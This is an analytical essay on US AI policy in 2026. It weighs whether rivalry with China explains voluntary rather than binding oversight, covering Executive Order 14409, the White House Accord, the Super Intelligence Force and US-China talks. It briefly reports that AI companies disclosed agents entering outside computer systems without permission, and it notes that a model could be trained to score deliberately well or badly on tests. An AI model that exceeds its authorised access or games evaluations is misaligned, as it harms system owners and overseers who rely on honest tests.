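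An agreed slowdown would protect the lead more reliably, and Trump has shown some interest in one. After meeting Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". Neither government gave details, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. The reporting rule needed no such agreement because it did not require American companies to slow down.

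## Did the AI incidents of 2026 reverse the retreat?

During 2026 the United States restored some of the AI oversight it had dropped, although Chinese developers remained only months behind. The change began in April, when Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, and limited access to trusted partners. In the following months, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission.

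The year is therefore a natural test of the rivalry explanation. If Washington refused to oversee AI because of competition with China, it should have kept refusing while the competition lasted, even as evidence of danger grew. The test is imperfect because the competition also changed. The gap in cyber ability narrowed, which should have made officials less willing to slow down. But Trump visited China in May and invited Xi to Washington in September, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, less hostile rivals take fewer risks.

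### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending American computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise protecting government networks. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

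Section 3 deals with frontier models. Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up this procedure:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
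3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help critical infrastructure prepare its defences.

A developer can decline to take part. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still comply with the order. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

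The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of these tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, but that the focus has shifted from AI safety to AI security. The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, though it could have met Biden's definition of a dual-use model.

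Trump's threshold is better than Biden's in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing power went into it. But officials cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer hands it over. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that sensitive details collected in federal systems could attract attackers, a risk that Biden's reporting rule also carried.

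The order does not name China. Trump wrote that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he mentioned "global AI dominance". The word "adversaries" appears once, in a passage on the theft of American technology. The order's text gives little support to the idea that China was the reason for keeping the tests voluntary, though the history of its drafts gives more.

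### From compulsory to voluntary

Officials had considered much stronger measures. Before drafting began in earnest, Vance and others suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose information and work with security agencies, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. Biden had based his reporting rule on the same law. Vance had played down safety in his Paris speech, so his suggestion is good evidence that Mythos had alarmed the White House.

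Early drafts would have required companies to share their models before release. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a later draft, which Politico published on 22 May, would have given the government 90 days with each covered model. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser, called Trump to stop a draft he thought too restrictive. Trump dropped it and told reporters that it "could have been a blocker".

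Many people in Washington then thought the order was dead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, writes that Trump signed it the following week with one change. That change was probably the cut from 90 days to 30, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the most significant revision. If so, officials had already made the draft voluntary before Sacks called and stopped it. That was a larger concession than the cut, and it is unclear why they made it.

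China was probably part of the reason for the shorter period. Sacks has warned that almost any guardrails could let China overtake the United States, and The Straits Times reports that officials were wary of undercutting the American lead. But Sacks has also argued that guardrails would concentrate power in a few large companies, and that existing liability laws already give developers enough reason to prevent harm. Neither of these arguments depends on China, and there is no public record of which of his arguments he used with Trump.

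The race argument was stronger here than against Biden's reporting rule. If every developer gave the government 90 days before releasing a model, each model would reach its first users three months late, a large part of a lead of four to eight months. The delay would be shorter if officials tested a model while its developer was still finishing it. A developer that feared falling behind could also have refused to take part.

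Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the signed order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Others thought it poorly designed. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered the planned system probably worse than nothing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the administration could use the government's role in choosing trusted partners against companies it was in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

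### Pressure without a rule

Londoño's fear soon looked reasonable. Within weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the safety of Mythos and of Fable, a related model for ordinary customers. Lutnick lifted the controls in early July. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI afterwards treated Trump's order as if it were compulsory.

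The companies therefore faced more pressure than the order's text suggests. But under a published rule, every developer would have known in advance what officials could demand. The export controls gave no such notice and applied to only one company, with which the administration was already feuding.

The episode also suggests that, for a few weeks, fear of what an American model could do, or hostility to Anthropic, mattered more to the government than competition with China. A government that cared most about staying ahead of China would have been reluctant to restrict one of its own leading developers.

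The agencies finished the testing framework by its August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They did not publish it, and in November the administration refused to release key documents about it.

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. It is harder to see why the terms a developer agrees to when it joins should be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It also criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on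 AI companies for money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Neither step would require revealing the tests.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow how quickly its models become more capable. He thought the best way to do this was to regulate every American frontier developer, because regulation would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed his position, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a more controlled pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

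Trump answered the next day, during a visit to Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government "can put guardrails" on AI but named none. He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" and predicted that the dangers would not materialise. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), a news agency report, adds that Trump thought winning would help with the risks.

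Three days earlier, reporters had asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, but that he worried the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win. He put the American lead at about a year.

When Trump first promised to revoke Biden's order in 2023, he complained about censorship, and his executive orders of January 2025 did not mention China. By September 2026, competition with China was his main public reason for avoiding new rules. That makes the rivalry explanation somewhat more plausible for 2026 than for the revocation, but he had opposed AI regulation before he gave this reason.

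Trump's estimate of the lead also weakens his case. A country a year ahead has more room for caution than one four months ahead, and most measurements put the gap at four to eight months. If Trump believed his own figure, he had less reason than his advisers to fear a short delay.

Trump's position had become unusual by then. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

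Sacks wrote that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should do so and stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, a Greek account based partly on The Washington Post. But if a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether companies chose it or Congress required it. Someone chiefly worried about China should have urged the companies not to slow down. Sacks's answer suggests that he objected more to government involvement than to lost speed. He may also have doubted that the companies really wanted to slow down, since he told them to stop claiming that their motives were entirely selfless.

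He was only partly right about permission. A single company can slow down without permission, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei and other executives had asked the government for an exemption so that they could coordinate on safety.

### The officials who wanted more oversight

Trump's advisers disagreed about AI safety throughout these months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted stronger protections. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that regulation could stifle innovation. Bessent had helped plan an independent regulator that would vet AI models. AI companies would help set its standards, as American brokerage firms do at the body that oversees them. The Straits Times reported in September that the plan was still in draft.

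All four men faced the same competition with China, so it cannot by itself explain why two of them opposed new rules. Bessent supported AI oversight and also pushed to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, so at least one senior official combined concern about China with support for oversight. Sacks had defended chip exports to the Gulf and called for few rules at home, positions that suited chip sellers and AI companies.

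Bessent was not consistently strict, since he saw no need for further limits on sales of Nvidia's older chips. His job may explain his views on safety better than any theory about China. The Treasury looks after the financial system, and after Anthropic's warning he had called Wall Street's leaders together to hear how exposed their firms were.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, less than three weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed a safety agreement with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Its official title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the White House calls it an accord on super intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it at length. Each company promised to:

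- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

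This is broader than the June order, which covers only tests of cyber abilities. The promise to monitor alignment also revives a concern that Lutnick left off the American testing institute's list of tasks in 2025.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single method of testing and names no common auditor. Each company chooses its own, who reports to the company's board. None of the four promises requires a company to publish the results, tell the government about them or hold back a dangerous model. The signatories did write that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

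At least four of the six companies had made similar promises before. Meta, Google and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden White House in 2023, and Nvidia joined in a second round. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that they included internal and external testing and carried no penalty for breaking them. The new accord adds the board committee and describes the auditor's job more fully. It is less demanding than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which did include a promise to hold back dangerous models.

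On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to set dates, according to a White House statement summarised by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because outsiders can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor, though they won't know what the auditor found unless the company tells them.

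### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting AI executives the week before. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this task force of officials. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

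Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

The reporting system resembles the rule that Trump ended in January 2025, but it covers failures that have already happened, so it would give less warning of a dangerous model still in training. It could be more useful than the old rule in one way, because actual failures can reveal weaknesses that tests missed.

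The leaders sternly warned the companies but did not cite a law that requires companies to report. They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg. They agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". If the advisers recommend binding rules, Trump's response will be a better test of the race argument than his remarks to reporters.

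### Talks with China

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The American side also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This was the first new American commitment of the year to include China, but neither government promised to test or limit anything.

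Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, and Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails". But in his speech to APEC leaders on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "control and stifle" AI. He told them that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

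The two statements are compatible if Trump is willing to bargain with Xi but not to accept rules written by a larger group of countries. His administration took a similar position in Paris in 2025, when it reportedly objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation.

Competition with China is a poor reason to reject shared rules in general, because a limit that bound both countries would not help China catch up. If Trump feared that China would cheat, or that the rules would favour it, he could demand inspections and careful drafting. His complaint about "globalist" regulation would apply even to a well-drafted agreement that China obeyed, so it seems to come more from his views on sovereignty than from competition with China.

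### How the new measures compare with the old

| Measure of 2026 | Earlier commitment | Scope | Legal force | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests under the June order | Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Narrower: cyber abilities only, though the government can test the models itself | Weaker: voluntary instead of compulsory | Less: the threshold is classified, while Biden's was public |
| White House Accord | Company commitments to Biden, 2023 | Similar, with a new role for company boards | The same: none | No promise to publish auditors' findings |
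| Reporting of incidents to the task force | Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Different: failures instead of training plans and tests | Weaker: no law cited | Reports go to the government |
| US–China dialogue | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Two countries instead of 28 and the EU | The same: none | Few details, while the declaration was published in full |

The reporting rule is the main loss in the table because it was the only earlier measure listed that was legally binding on American companies. Neither of its partial replacements is binding. The government may still learn more about cyber risks from the classified tests than it did from the old reports, since officials can try the model themselves instead of reading the developer's results. But the voluntary tests planned in Biden's October 2024 memorandum would have covered more kinds of danger.

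### Did rivalry prevent binding rules?

Competition with China did not stop the United States from restoring some oversight. Chinese models were closer to American ones in 2026 than in 2025, yet Trump approved tests before release, briefly allowed controls on Anthropic's models and endorsed outside audits. Mythos and the later incidents are the most likely causes of this change. The November 2026 elections may have contributed, since Democrats were attacking the administration for doing too little about AI, and Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote.

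Rivalry with China probably contributed to the limits on that oversight. Trump, who made the final decisions, repeatedly gave China as his reason for avoiding new restrictions. He also shortened the testing period after hearing from an adviser who believed that guardrails could lose America its lead, which was a reasonable concern about a 90-day wait. Without the competition, Bessent and Cairncross would have had a better chance of winning the argument, at least over the length of the review.

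This grade is less secure because Trump and Sacks may have had reasons besides competition with China to resist regulation. Trump disliked "burdensome" rules long before he talked about a race, and The Straits Times attributes his reluctance partly to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were investing in AI. Those motives might have led to a voluntary system even without China. Sacks was also willing to let companies slow down on their own, which suggests that speed was not his main concern.

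Notes of Sacks's call to Trump in May would help settle the question. If Sacks talked mainly about China, and Trump had been ready to sign until then, the grade would be firmer. If he talked mainly about costs and the power of large companies, rivalry was *mostly justification*. The drafts from April and May matter even more, because they should show who removed the requirement to share models and whether anyone mentioned China at the time.
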